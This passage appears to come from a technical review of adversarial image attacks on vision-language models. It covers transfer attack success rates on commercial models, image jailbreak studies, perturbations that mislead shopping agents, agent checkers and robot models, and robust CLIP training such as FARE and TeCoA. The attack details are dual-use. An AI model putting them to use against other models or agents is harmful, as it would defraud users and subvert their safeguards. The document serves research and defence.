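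$$\text{ASR}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge t]$$

The usual threshold is 0.5. According to the judge's instructions, a score from 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. Scores from 0.8 to 0.9 require the same subject and highly related descriptions. Wang and colleagues report what happens as the threshold rises:

| Attack and victim | 0.5 (%) | 0.6 (%) | 0.7 (%) | 0.8 (%) | 0.9 (%) |
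|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 68.1 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 22.4 | 6.4 |
| PRAF-Attack on GPT-4o | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 20.6 |
| M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | 23.0 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |

Raising the success threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes nearly half of PRAF-Attack's successes on GPT-5.4. The gap between models also depends on the threshold. PRAF-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is about 1.5 times its rate on GPT-5.4 at 0.5, and three times at 0.8. The threshold can also change which attack ranks higher. On GPT-4o, MPCAttack succeeds more often than M-Attack-v2 at 0.5 (87.9% against 83.9%) but less often at 0.8 (38.3% against 39.5%).

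Lowering the threshold raises the measured success rate. At 0.3, where two descriptions need to share only a general theme, Yuan and colleagues found that M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 23.4% to 55.4%, and FRA-Attack's from 44.5% to 75.4%. A different threshold may therefore explain part of the gap between the 90% in the M-Attack paper's subtitle and the 68.1% that Wang and colleagues measured on GPT-4o.

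Some of the successes at 0.3 are probably coincidence. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, three early attacks that failed almost everywhere else counted as successful on 54% to 68% of pairs at 0.3, but on only 11% to 16% at 0.5. The judge apparently rates many of Gemma's descriptions of unrelated pictures as similar. Scoring unattacked pairs in the same way would show how large this effect is for each model.

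The judge's instructions also add some leniency, since it must ignore fine details and must not mark a description down for extra information. If the source image shows a dog and the target image shows a fire hydrant, "a dog beside a fire hydrant" could count as a success even though the model still recognised the dog.

As a check without a judge, Yuan and colleagues counted how many descriptions contained key words from the target. FRA-Attack still came first in most comparisons. This supports the ranking of the attacks, but it doesn't say which threshold is right. That depends on the harm. Making a shopping assistant mistake one kind of product for another needs only the right subject, whereas planting a particular false detail needs a much closer match. (Whether a wrong description also leads a model or an agent to do what the attacker wants is a separate question.)

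### Would a person notice?

A budget of 16/255 is four times the level at which Schlarmann and colleagues think an attentive user could notice a change, and targeted attacks lose most of their power below it. Yuan and colleagues varied the budget of FRA-Attack on three commercial models:

| Budget | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0 |
| 8/255 | 28.3 |
| 16/255 | 60.0 |
| 32/255 | 80.0 |

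An attacker who has to stay near the limit of visibility would thus fail on about 24 of 25 pairs with this method.

The budget is only an upper limit, so the typical change is smaller. Researchers often report it as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With colour values between 0 and 1, and d as the root of the mean squared change, the formula is

$$\text{PSNR}=-20\log_{10} d$$

Any image within a budget of 4/255 has a PSNR of at least 36.1 dB. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 28.2 dB for PRAF-Attack, which corresponds to a typical change of about 10/255. They consider the visual quality comparable to that of most other attacks at this budget, but comparing attacked images with each other doesn't establish that a person would take one for an ordinary photograph. PSNR measurements for IAU-FOA cover only three example images, with an average of 30.9 dB.

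Results for attacks without a pixel limit should be considered separately from those with one. AdvDiffVLM alters images with an image generator. When Wang and colleagues let it change pixels by more than 16/255, it succeeded on 30.4% of pairs for Claude 4.6 but left visible flaws in the images. Yuan and colleagues held every attack to 16/255, and AdvDiffVLM's success rate was at most 1% on two Claude 4.6 models.

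Visible grain matters much less to someone who uploads a picture to get it past an automated check that no person watches.

### Unknown processing and other surrogates

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what happens to an uploaded image before it reaches the model. The service may shrink it, cut it into tiles or compress it again. Attacks that succeeded on commercial models survived whatever processing was in place, but that processing may have stopped others.

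Deliberate tests suggest how much image processing could affect an attack's success. Jia and colleagues processed attacked images before sending them to six commercial models. JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. On four open models, Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered PRAF-Attack's success rate by more, from 88.6% to 70.1%. Attack success on two commercial models with identical encoders could therefore differ by 5 to 25 points because their developers prepare images differently.

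The surrogates have changed too. MPCAttack, PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA combine three CLIP encoders with the encoder of a small InternVL3 model and with DINOv2. Wang and colleagues measured what the two additions contribute by giving them to M-Attack, which normally uses only CLIP:

| Victim | M-Attack, three CLIP surrogates (%) | M-Attack, all five surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 66.6 | 75.0 |
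| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 63.1 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 43.1 | 66.1 |

The largest gain was on an InternVL model, and one of the new surrogates is from the same family. The shared family can't be the only reason, because the other InternVL model gained less than Qwen2.5-VL did.

This experiment also casts doubt on a comparison in the IAU-FOA study. Jia and colleagues state that they gave nearly all rival attacks the same five surrogates. But their figure for M-Attack on InternVL3-78B is 44.0%, close to what Wang and colleagues measured with CLIP alone and far below the 66.1% Wang and colleagues measured with all five. Jia and colleagues' figures for FOA and M-Attack-v2 on this model show the same pattern. Part of IAU-FOA's lead over these three attacks may therefore come from better surrogates. The comparison with MPCAttack is more reliable, since that attack uses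 all five by design.

Attacks built on CLIP encoders alone can still often succeed against commercial models. FRA-Attack uses only three CLIP encoders, and on the full set of 1,000 pairs it succeeded on 44.5% against GPT-5.4 and 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6.

### Does success reveal a CLIP encoder?

It is tempting to conclude that a model misled by CLIP perturbations must contain CLIP or something close to it. Whether that follows depends on how much more often the attack works on models with CLIP than on models without it:

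$$\frac{P(\text{CLIP}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{CLIP})}{P(\text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{CLIP})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{other})}$$

Open models, whose encoders are known, give a rough value for the last fraction. IAU-FOA succeeded on 88.5% of pairs for LLaVA-1.6, which has a CLIP encoder, and on 82.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has a custom encoder, a ratio of about 1.08. At that ratio, a success would raise a 50% estimate that a commercial model contains CLIP to 52%. The rate was 91.0% on InternVL3-14B, which doesn't use CLIP either, so a success could even be slight evidence against CLIP.

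Attacks that use only CLIP surrogates, which should be more revealing, also work on models with quite different encoders. Yuan and colleagues tested FRA-Attack on six open models whose encoders come from several families, including SigLIP and Apple's AIMv2. It succeeded on more than half of the pairs for every model except Gemma 3. The results fit better with the idea that encoders learn similar features because they train on similar pictures and have to tell the same things apart. This is also the simplest explanation for why DINOv2, which was trained without captions, can serve as a surrogate.

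A developer's statement about its own encoder would be much better evidence than any success rate. Without one, outsiders can only compare how different attacks do on the same models. Untargeted attacks spoiled about as many captions on GPT-5.4 as on the older GPT-4o, but targeted attacks succeeded much less often. M-Attack's success rate fell from 68.1% to 23.0%, and PRAF-Attack's from 92.5% to 60.8%. Perhaps GPT-5.4's encoder is as easy to disturb as GPT-4o's but has less in common with the open ones, so the disturbance less often looks like the target. A change in image processing or in the language model could produce the same pattern, and only OpenAI can check which explanation is right.

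## Can such images control what a model or an agent does?

An attacked image can make a model misidentify its contents, such as mistaking a horse for a giraffe, or produce something it should refuse, such as abusive text. The attacks that made commercial models describe a different picture, chosen by the attacker, caused the first kind of error and are weak evidence that an image can cause the second.

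If a perturbed image had exactly the same patch tokens as an ordinary picture, the model would respond to both in the same way and refuse a harmful request just as often. An attacker who wants more than the ordinary picture would achieve generally needs tokens that push one particular language model away from refusing, and these are hard to find without that model's weights.

### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

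Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, carried out the largest early test of whether jailbreak images work on models other than those used to create them. They used more than 40 open vision-language models with different encoders, language models and training data. They computed images on 30 of these models, one at a time, and tried each image on the others. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the answers were.

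Every image worked on the surrogate model it was optimised on, usually within 500 steps and for many different requests. None worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. The failures on models with the same encoder suggest that the output condition, rather than the encoder condition, was not met.

Using more surrogates did not make the images transfer either, although it had made X-Transfer's patterns much more effective. The researchers computed three images, each on eight models, and each image jailbroke all eight of its surrogates but no model outside that group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which suggests that an attacker can vary an image in enough ways to exploit each surrogate's peculiarities separately. By the researchers' rough count, there are about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible 512 × 512 images, compared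 with about $10^{100}$ possible texts of the short kind that had jailbroken several language models at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that these images transferred only between closely related models. Four models started from the same CLIP encoder, language model and projector weights, and had overlapping training data. An image computed on one of them raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the surrogate. Further training of a single model weakened the effect. An image computed after one pass through the training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% without an attack.

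The attack used eight closely related models as surrogates and scored near the maximum on most of the other related models. It still failed on a model whose developers first trained the projector alone, then trained it together with the language model. That model started from the same weights and differed only in the extra projector-only stage, so the result is good evidence that the projector affects whether the attack transfers.

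### Why misperception transfers more easily

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failures with a distinction between a model's input data and its internal representations. Take two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x. The second uses a rotated version of that representation, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and compensates by reading it with the weights $Q^{T}w$. A change to the input x has the same effect on both. A change δ to the representation does not:

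$$\text{first network: } w\cdot\delta\qquad\text{second network: } w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second is on average only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large, and half the time it has the wrong sign. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for a language model's word vectors, the ratio is 1.2%.

According to Gupta and colleagues, text is the real data of such a vision-language model, while an image acts more like a change to the language model's internal state. To test this, they computed text-only jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the surrogate and victim had the same type of language model. Sharing an encoder made little difference. They also produced image jailbreaks that transferred,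 but only between models whose representations after the projector were closely aligned.

These failures may be compatible with the successful attacks on commercial models, because an image still has to pass through the encoder. Different encoders have learnt to recognise the same things in ordinary pictures, and each language model has learnt to interpret its own encoder's output. An attack that makes a picture look like a dog can therefore transfer between models, but a jailbreak image that depends on unusual vectors inside one language model lacks this advantage, because another model may give those vectors a different meaning or none.

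Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 finding that image jailbreaks transfer poorly between models no longer holds as a general rule. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an image attack that transfers strongly across models and harmful requests. It also confirms that earlier methods transferred poorly, so the 2024 study remains a fair account of the attacks it tested. Schaeffer and colleagues had warned that computing the images differently might change their findings. The newer claim comes from the attack's developers, and testing the attack on the 2024 study's models would show how far the claim extends.

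### Do robust encoders reduce toxic output?

An attacker who has a model's weights can craft images against it directly, without relying on transfer from another model. Malik and colleagues tested whether encoders trained to resist ordinary perturbations also make white-box jailbreaks less effective, though the encoders weren't trained for that purpose. They combined attacked images with about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and used an automatic classifier to count the outputs that contained insults, threats, obscenity or other toxic language.

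The test included FARE, the encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues made robust in *Robust CLIP*, and Sim-CLIP, a similar encoder. It also included AdvXLCLIP-L, whose developers trained it adversarially from the start on web images and captions. The table shows the number of toxic outputs.

| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
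| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, language model and projector also trained on attacked images | 196 | 252 | 261 |

With perturbations of up to 16/255, every robust encoder cut the number of toxic outputs by more than half. At 128/255, which allows each colour value to change by half its range, the model produced more toxic text with FARE than with ordinary CLIP. FARE's training had used perturbations of only 4/255. Someone trying to jailbreak their own assistant has no reason to hide the change to the image, so the larger perturbations are realistic here.

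It is less clear whether FARE is worse than ordinary CLIP at 128/255. Any perturbation that fits a budget of 16/255 also fits one of 64/255, so a perfect attack could never do worse with the larger budget. Yet the count for ordinary CLIP fell by 70 at the larger budget, so the attack evidently misses some of the best perturbations. FARE's excess of 85 over ordinary CLIP is hardly larger than that drop. FARE's own rise from 299 to 626 is much too large to be explained by the attack's missed perturbations.

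Malik and colleagues give no count for unattacked images in this test. Some of the prompts would probably produce toxic text with any image, so the attack may not have caused all of the roughly 200 to 270 toxic outputs with AdvXLCLIP-L. The classifier also detects offensive language rather than useful help with something dangerous, and a robust encoder might affect the two differently.

### When a misperception is enough

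An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions, such as clicking a button or placing an order. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy the cheapest coffee machine. Buying a coffee machine breaks no rule that would make the agent refuse, so an attacker only has to make it misjudge which machine to buy.

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested such attacks on 200 simulated shopping pages, each with a cheap product and an expensive one. They perturbed only the picture of the expensive product, by up to 8/255, and left the printed prices unchanged. In white-box tests, an agent built on Qwen-VL chose the expensive product in 82% of cases and one built on LLaVA-1.6 in 79%. Without an attack, each did so in 4% of cases. Random noise of the same size raised the Qwen-VL agent's rate to only 7%, so image degradation alone doesn't explain the failures.

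The attack aimed both to make a click on the expensive product more likely and to move the picture's embedding closer to the average embedding of 500 cheap products. Using only the second aim, which involves no action, the attack still succeeded in 39% of cases. This is fairly direct evidence that a misperception can be enough for the attack to work. The agents' explanations are consistent with this, as one agent called the expensive product "the most basic model".

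Perturbations computed on two open models also worked on GPT-4o (41%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (39%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (35%). With only one open model, the rates were between 9% and 13%. All three commercial models date from 2024, and each test was a single choice of where to click, not a complete purchase. The attacker also had to know where the product would appear on the screen. A real seller would often have to guess this, so an attack on a live shop would probably succeed less often.

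Qian and Kang compared image encoders in a small additional test. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, figures they call indicative. The 82% matches their white-box result, but the other three figures measure transfer, so they don't show that SigLIP or InternViT would resist an attack computed using its own weights.

The robust encoder from *Robust CLIP* reduced the success rate of white-box attacks on the Qwen-VL agent only from 82% to 58%. Qian and Kang suggest that robust training counters large, arbitrary shifts of the embedding but not shifts towards a meaningful region, which is doubtful because that training penalises shifts in any direction. Separately checking the price before each purchase reduced the rate to 12%, because the check doesn't depend on how the model interprets the product's picture. The two defences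 together reduced the rate to 9%, but they also reduced accuracy without an attack from 96% to 87%.

### Agents with several components

Many agents combine several models, and each one that sees the attacker's picture can spread the error. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measured this on 200 tasks in simulated shops, classified advertisements and a forum. The attacker controlled one picture, usually less than 5% of the visible page, and could change its pixels by up to 16/256. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as adding a particular product to the basket or reporting a false colour.

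Some of the agents used a captioner, a smaller open model that describes each picture for the main model. Using the captioner's weights, the attacker got the false message into 92% of captions. An agent built on GPT-4o then carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of cases, and one built on the older GPT-4V did so in up to 67%.

Without an open captioner, the attacker had to compute the perturbation on four public CLIP encoders and rely on transfer. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them supported the attacker's goal, and the attack succeeded in 19% of cases, compared with 10% when the agent used no captions. A captioner can help an agent with its ordinary tasks, but an open one gives attackers full access to part of the system, even when the main model is private.

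The drop from 92% to 31% means that GPT-4o acted on about a third of the captioner's false captions, compared with about half of the false captions it wrote itself. This may be because a perturbation computed for the captioner has little effect on how GPT-4o reads the page, so the picture contradicts the caption. A perturbation that makes GPT-4o write a false caption has already made it misread the picture.

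Wu and colleagues then added a component to check the main model's decisions. An evaluator reviews what the agent has done and can trigger a second attempt, guided by written advice. A value function scores several possible actions so the agent can choose the best. They gave each component either correct or false captions to separate the effects of attacking one or both. The table shows how often the GPT-4o agent achieved the attacker's goal.

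| Added component | Only the main model attacked (%) | Both attacked (%) | Only the added component attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | – |
| Evaluator | 25 | 36 | 8 |
| Value function | 26 | 38 | 8 |

A checker blocks some of the wrong actions if it receives correct information, but approves more of them if it receives the same false caption as the main model. It may then also reject a correct action and advise a wrong one. A rise from 31% to 36% on 200 tasks is only about ten cases, so the evidence that an attacked checker is worse than none is fairly weak. The difference of 11 or 12 percentage points between a protected checker and an attacked one is more convincing.

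The researchers also had GPT-4o caption each picture separately and replace any text that disagreed with its caption. Attacks on the captioner then almost never succeeded. However, the CLIP-based attack had already misled GPT-4o in 38% of cases, so an attacker who knows about the check could target GPT-4o instead.

### Robots

Vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements, often contain encoders like those in other vision-language models. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, computed a visible patch that can be placed in the camera's view. The attack pushes the encoder's patch tokens away from their values on the clean image and disturbs their similarity to the words of the instruction. It requires the encoder's weights, but not the rest of the model's weights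 or any knowledge of the robot arm.

In simulation, the patch made several recent models fail their tasks substantially more often. The researchers call the attack "model-agnostic" because the same method applies to different models, but attackers still need the encoder of each model they attack. The attack is also untargeted, so attackers can make the robot fail, which can be dangerous in itself, but can't choose how it moves.

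Such failures can also occur without a deliberate attack. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a study of attacks on these models, cites experiments in which noise and changes in brightness significantly reduced a robot's accuracy in handling objects. Researchers therefore need to compare an adversarial patch with a random one of the same size before they attribute all of the damage to the attack.

Xu, Koh and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder of OpenVLA, the model most vulnerable to their patch, so that it produced similar tokens with and without a patch in view. The robot then failed less often under both their own attack and earlier attacks computed through the whole model.

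## How is a CLIP encoder made robust, and at what cost?

Xu, Koh and colleagues protected a robot's encoder by training it on images that contained their patch. Since 2022, researchers have hardened CLIP against small perturbations in a similar way, by attacking the encoder during training and correcting its errors. The hardened encoders keep a good part of their accuracy under attacks that reduce ordinary CLIP's accuracy to zero. But they are less accurate on unaltered images, by an amount that depends on the loss function and the size of the perturbations used in training.

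### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the most damaging version of each image within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

The inner maximization is an attack that raises the loss, and training the encoder to lower that loss is the outer minimization. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so for each batch, training runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the resulting images. It has to compute new perturbations each time because old ones become less effective as the weights change. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the encoder, so an update with ten steps takes about eleven times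 as much compute as an ordinary one.

The toy score with 150,528 weights of ±0.001 shows why such training can reduce accuracy on clean images. Suppose that every colour value in a typical giraffe picture lies 0.01 from neutral, in the direction that raises the score. Each value is very weak evidence, but together they add about 1.5, and the model labels the picture correctly. An attacker with a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, can move every value by more than 0.01, which lowers the score by 2.36 to about −0.9 and changes the label.

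At that budget, the clues do more harm than good, so adversarial training makes the model ignore them and rely on larger differences. At 2/255, the attack takes away only 1.18, so the model can keep using the clues. In this simple picture, a larger training budget makes the model give up more of the faint clues that help with clean images.

### TeCoA and its class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind for CLIP in 2022 and called it TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It starts from the finished CLIP model, leaves the text encoder alone and trains the image encoder on ImageNet. For an image x of class y, the loss is

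$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_K$ are the sentences for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Apart from the temperature, which this version of the formula leaves out, it is the loss that an attacker maximises against a zero-shot classifier. TeCoA trains the encoder to keep a perturbed image closer to the sentence for its own class than to the other 999.

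Schlarmann and colleagues object that the encoder learns to separate only those 1,000 sentences. The loss does not penalise it for merging two car models that ImageNet does not list, even if the original CLIP could tell them apart.

They also object to the cosine similarity because it ignores the length of the embedding. If training turned an embedding of (3, 4) into (6, 8), the TeCoA loss would stay the same, but a projector that reads the raw embedding would receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on. The researchers concede that retraining the projector could fix this, but they see no easy remedy for TeCoA's dependence on a fixed list of classes.

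### FARE keeps the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, uses no class names or labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and penalises the new encoder φ for every departure from the copy's embedding of the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The perturbation budget includes δ = 0, so the loss can be small only if the new encoder also maps the clean image to nearly the same embedding as the old one did. The loss also counts changes in the embedding's length, so turning (3, 4) into (6, 8) would give a loss of 25.

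To compare the two methods, the researchers measured the average squared distance from the original clean embedding on 500 held-out ImageNet images. The attack had a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
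| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA moved the embeddings of clean images further than the attack moved FARE's. This test measures exactly what FARE minimises, so FARE was bound to do well. TeCoA could still be a good classifier, since an encoder's embeddings can be consistent with each other while being far from the original ones. But a large shift is a problem for any component trained on the original embeddings.

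### What the theorem guarantees

The inequality that limits what an attack on an embedding can achieve also applies to two encoders applied to the same image. Replacing the original encoder with the new one changes the image's cosine similarity to any text by at most twice the distance between the two image embeddings, divided by the length of the longer one. This is because cosine similarity is the inner product of two embeddings scaled to length 1, so the change can't exceed the distance between the two scaled image embeddings. Scaling at most doubles the original distance relative to the length of the longer embedding.

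The bound holds for every text, including classes that are not in ImageNet, which in principle answers the first objection to TeCoA. In practice it is too loose to guarantee that a label stays the same. In the earlier example, "horse" led "giraffe" by 0.06, so the label is safe if no similarity changes by more than 0.03. The bound guarantees this only if the embedding moves by at most 1.5% of its length. FARE's average squared distance of 32.7 corresponds to a distance of about 5.7, so the embedding would have to be about 380 long. CLIP's embeddings must be much shorter, because attacks on ordinary CLIP moved them by only about 30, which would hardly change the direction of a vector of length 380. The evidence that FARE preserves accuracy therefore comes from experiments.

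The theorem also compares the encoders on the same unaltered image, so it does not cover attacks. The same inequality holds for a perturbed image, where the relevant distance is the one in FARE's loss. But PGD finds only a lower bound on the largest distance, and only for the training images.

FARE's loss uses only the embedding of the CLS token, so it does not directly constrain the patch tokens that LLaVA reads. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all tokens, but this took more memory and computing time without improving the results.

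### Accuracy after two epochs

The researchers trained FARE for two epochs on ImageNet, with ten steps of PGD per image, and estimated that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. A rough count gives a similar figure. Two epochs over 1.28 million images, with about eleven passes through the network per image each time, make 28 million passes, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP's 32 epochs over 400 million images.

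They trained TeCoA with the same settings and tested all the ViT-L/14 encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. The attack combined two versions of APGD, each run for 100 iterations.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean (%) | Others, clean (%) | Others, 2/255 (%) | Others, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
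| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA was more accurate than ordinary CLIP on clean ImageNet pictures because it had trained on their labels. On the other datasets it lost 13 to 19 percentage points, about twice as much as FARE, which supports the objection about fixed class texts. The results on a dataset of car models also support it: accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA trained at 2/255, but only to 70.5% with FARE. But on satellite pictures both methods fell from 62.6% to about 26%, so keeping the embeddings of ImageNet photographs close to the originals doesn't preserve accuracy on images that look very different.

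FARE's advantage over TeCoA is clearer on clean images than on attacked ones. When both methods trained at 2/255, TeCoA was more robust to attacks at 4/255. When both trained at 4/255, FARE led by half a point against attacks at 4/255, but this lead depends on one dataset, PCAM. PCAM consists of tissue samples in two classes, so an encoder that gives the same answer for every image scores about 50%, and no attack can lower its score. FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% with one. Without PCAM, both methods score about 31% under these attacks.

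FARE's advantage over TeCoA on datasets other than ImageNet holds even against a stronger version of TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues trained their own TeCoA version of the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder at 1/255, and it reached 70.3% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 54.6% for the original TeCoA encoder. On the other datasets, their version averaged 53.1% and FARE averaged 60.5%.

The learning rate also affects the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. Raising it tenfold increased a smaller FARE encoder's accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. The researchers chose the lower rate because they wanted an encoder for general use.

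### Captions instead of class names

Most later methods keep the min-max scheme and change the loss. PMG-AFT (2024) trains on class names, as TeCoA does, and adds guidance from the original CLIP. According to Malik and colleagues, Sim-CLIP keeps the trained encoder close to the original embedding, as FARE does.

QT-AFT, the method that Waseda and colleagues developed after measuring what different attack objectives do to an image, adds a text to FARE's loss. The text is a description of the whole picture in about 50 words, which an open vision-language model writes before training starts. If $t_i$ is the description of image $x_i$, the loss for a batch of N images is

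$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\big\|\phi(x_i+\delta_i)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\psi(t_j))/\tau}}\right]$$

The attacker in the inner loop tries to raise both parts by moving the image away from its original embedding and from its description. Waseda and colleagues set λ to 10 and compared the methods on ViT-B/16, with training and attacks at 4/255. The averages cover 16 datasets other than ImageNet, and the last column leaves out PCAM.

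| Method | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Attacked, without PCAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 43.1 | 23.6 | 21.9 |
| FARE | 50.3 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| QT-AFT with class names | 49.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| QT-AFT with descriptions | 51.6 | 25.8 | 24.6 |

FARE again scored 48.0% on PCAM both with and without an attack. With PCAM excluded, it was the least robust method in the table. QT-AFT still ranked first. The comparison between QT-AFT's two versions is the best evidence for using descriptions, because the versions differ only in their text.

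On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT was more accurate than FARE on clean images (57.2% compared with 54.5%) but slightly less accurate under attack (24.7% compared with 25.5%). As on ViT-B/16, excluding PCAM reverses the order under attack, but QT-AFT's lead is much smaller here (24.3% compared with 23.5%).

Waseda and colleagues also removed different types of words from the descriptions to see which ones matter. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered accuracy under attack from 25.8% to 24.3%, so they conclude that describing an object's properties helps. But keeping only the nouns, which also removes adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. Each version was trained only once, so differences of a percentage point or so may be chance. Removing the nouns had a larger effect on a dataset of textures, whose class names are adjectives such as "striped", raising accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%.

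### Training on a hierarchy of classes

A wolf is also a canine and a carnivore. Dong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), found that encoders trained on narrow classes such as "wolf" resist attacks poorly when the attacker aims at the broader class. Their method places each class in a tree and computes one perturbation that has to do damage at every level:

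$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{l=0}^{L}\Big(1-\frac{l}{L+1}\Big)L_l(x+\delta)$$

Here $L_l$ is the classification loss at level l, where level 0 is the narrowest. With L = 5, the narrowest level has a weight of 1 and the broadest a weight of 1/6. Each image embedding represents a single picture, so the method makes an embedding for a broad class such as "canine" by averaging those of the wolves and dogs in a batch. It measures distances in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the room grows quickly with distance from the centre. Broad classes lie near the centre, and the many narrow ones lie further out, where there is enough room for them.

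On ViT-B/32, with perturbations of 1/255 in both training and attacks, the method averaged 62.1% accuracy on clean images and 44.3% on attacked ones across 15 datasets. FARE scored 59.7% and 37.9%, and TeCoA scored 52.6% and 38.9%. The hierarchy seems to contribute little. Under a stronger attack, classifying at each level with ordinary distances gave 38.2% accuracy, hardly better than TeCoA's 37.6%. The full method, which adds hyperbolic distances and several further loss terms, reached 42.7%.

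The new method's lead may come partly from how the researchers trained the older methods. Their TeCoA encoder scored 58.7% on clean ImageNet images, while Schlarmann and colleagues' TeCoA encoder scored 70.3% with the same type of encoder, training budget and dataset. The new method scored 61.2%. The differences might be smaller if every method were trained with its best settings.

The method also perturbs the text embeddings during training and updates the last layer of the text encoder, which the other methods leave frozen. This gives it some protection against attacks that also change the text. Under Co-Attack, which alters both the image and the text, its accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 25.1% for FARE. Its accuracy was still about 12 points lower than under attacks on the image alone.

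On ViT-L encoders, Dong and colleagues' method beat TeCoA by 3.5 points under PGD and by 5.8 points under the stronger AutoAttack. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robustness score that needs no attack. It compares where a model is sensitive to changes in an image with the image's visible structure, since robust models tend to be most sensitive along real edges and shapes. Using images unrelated to the task, the score ranked about 83% of model pairs in the same order as an attack would, which makes it useful for roughly sorting a large collection of models.

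### Adversarial training on web data

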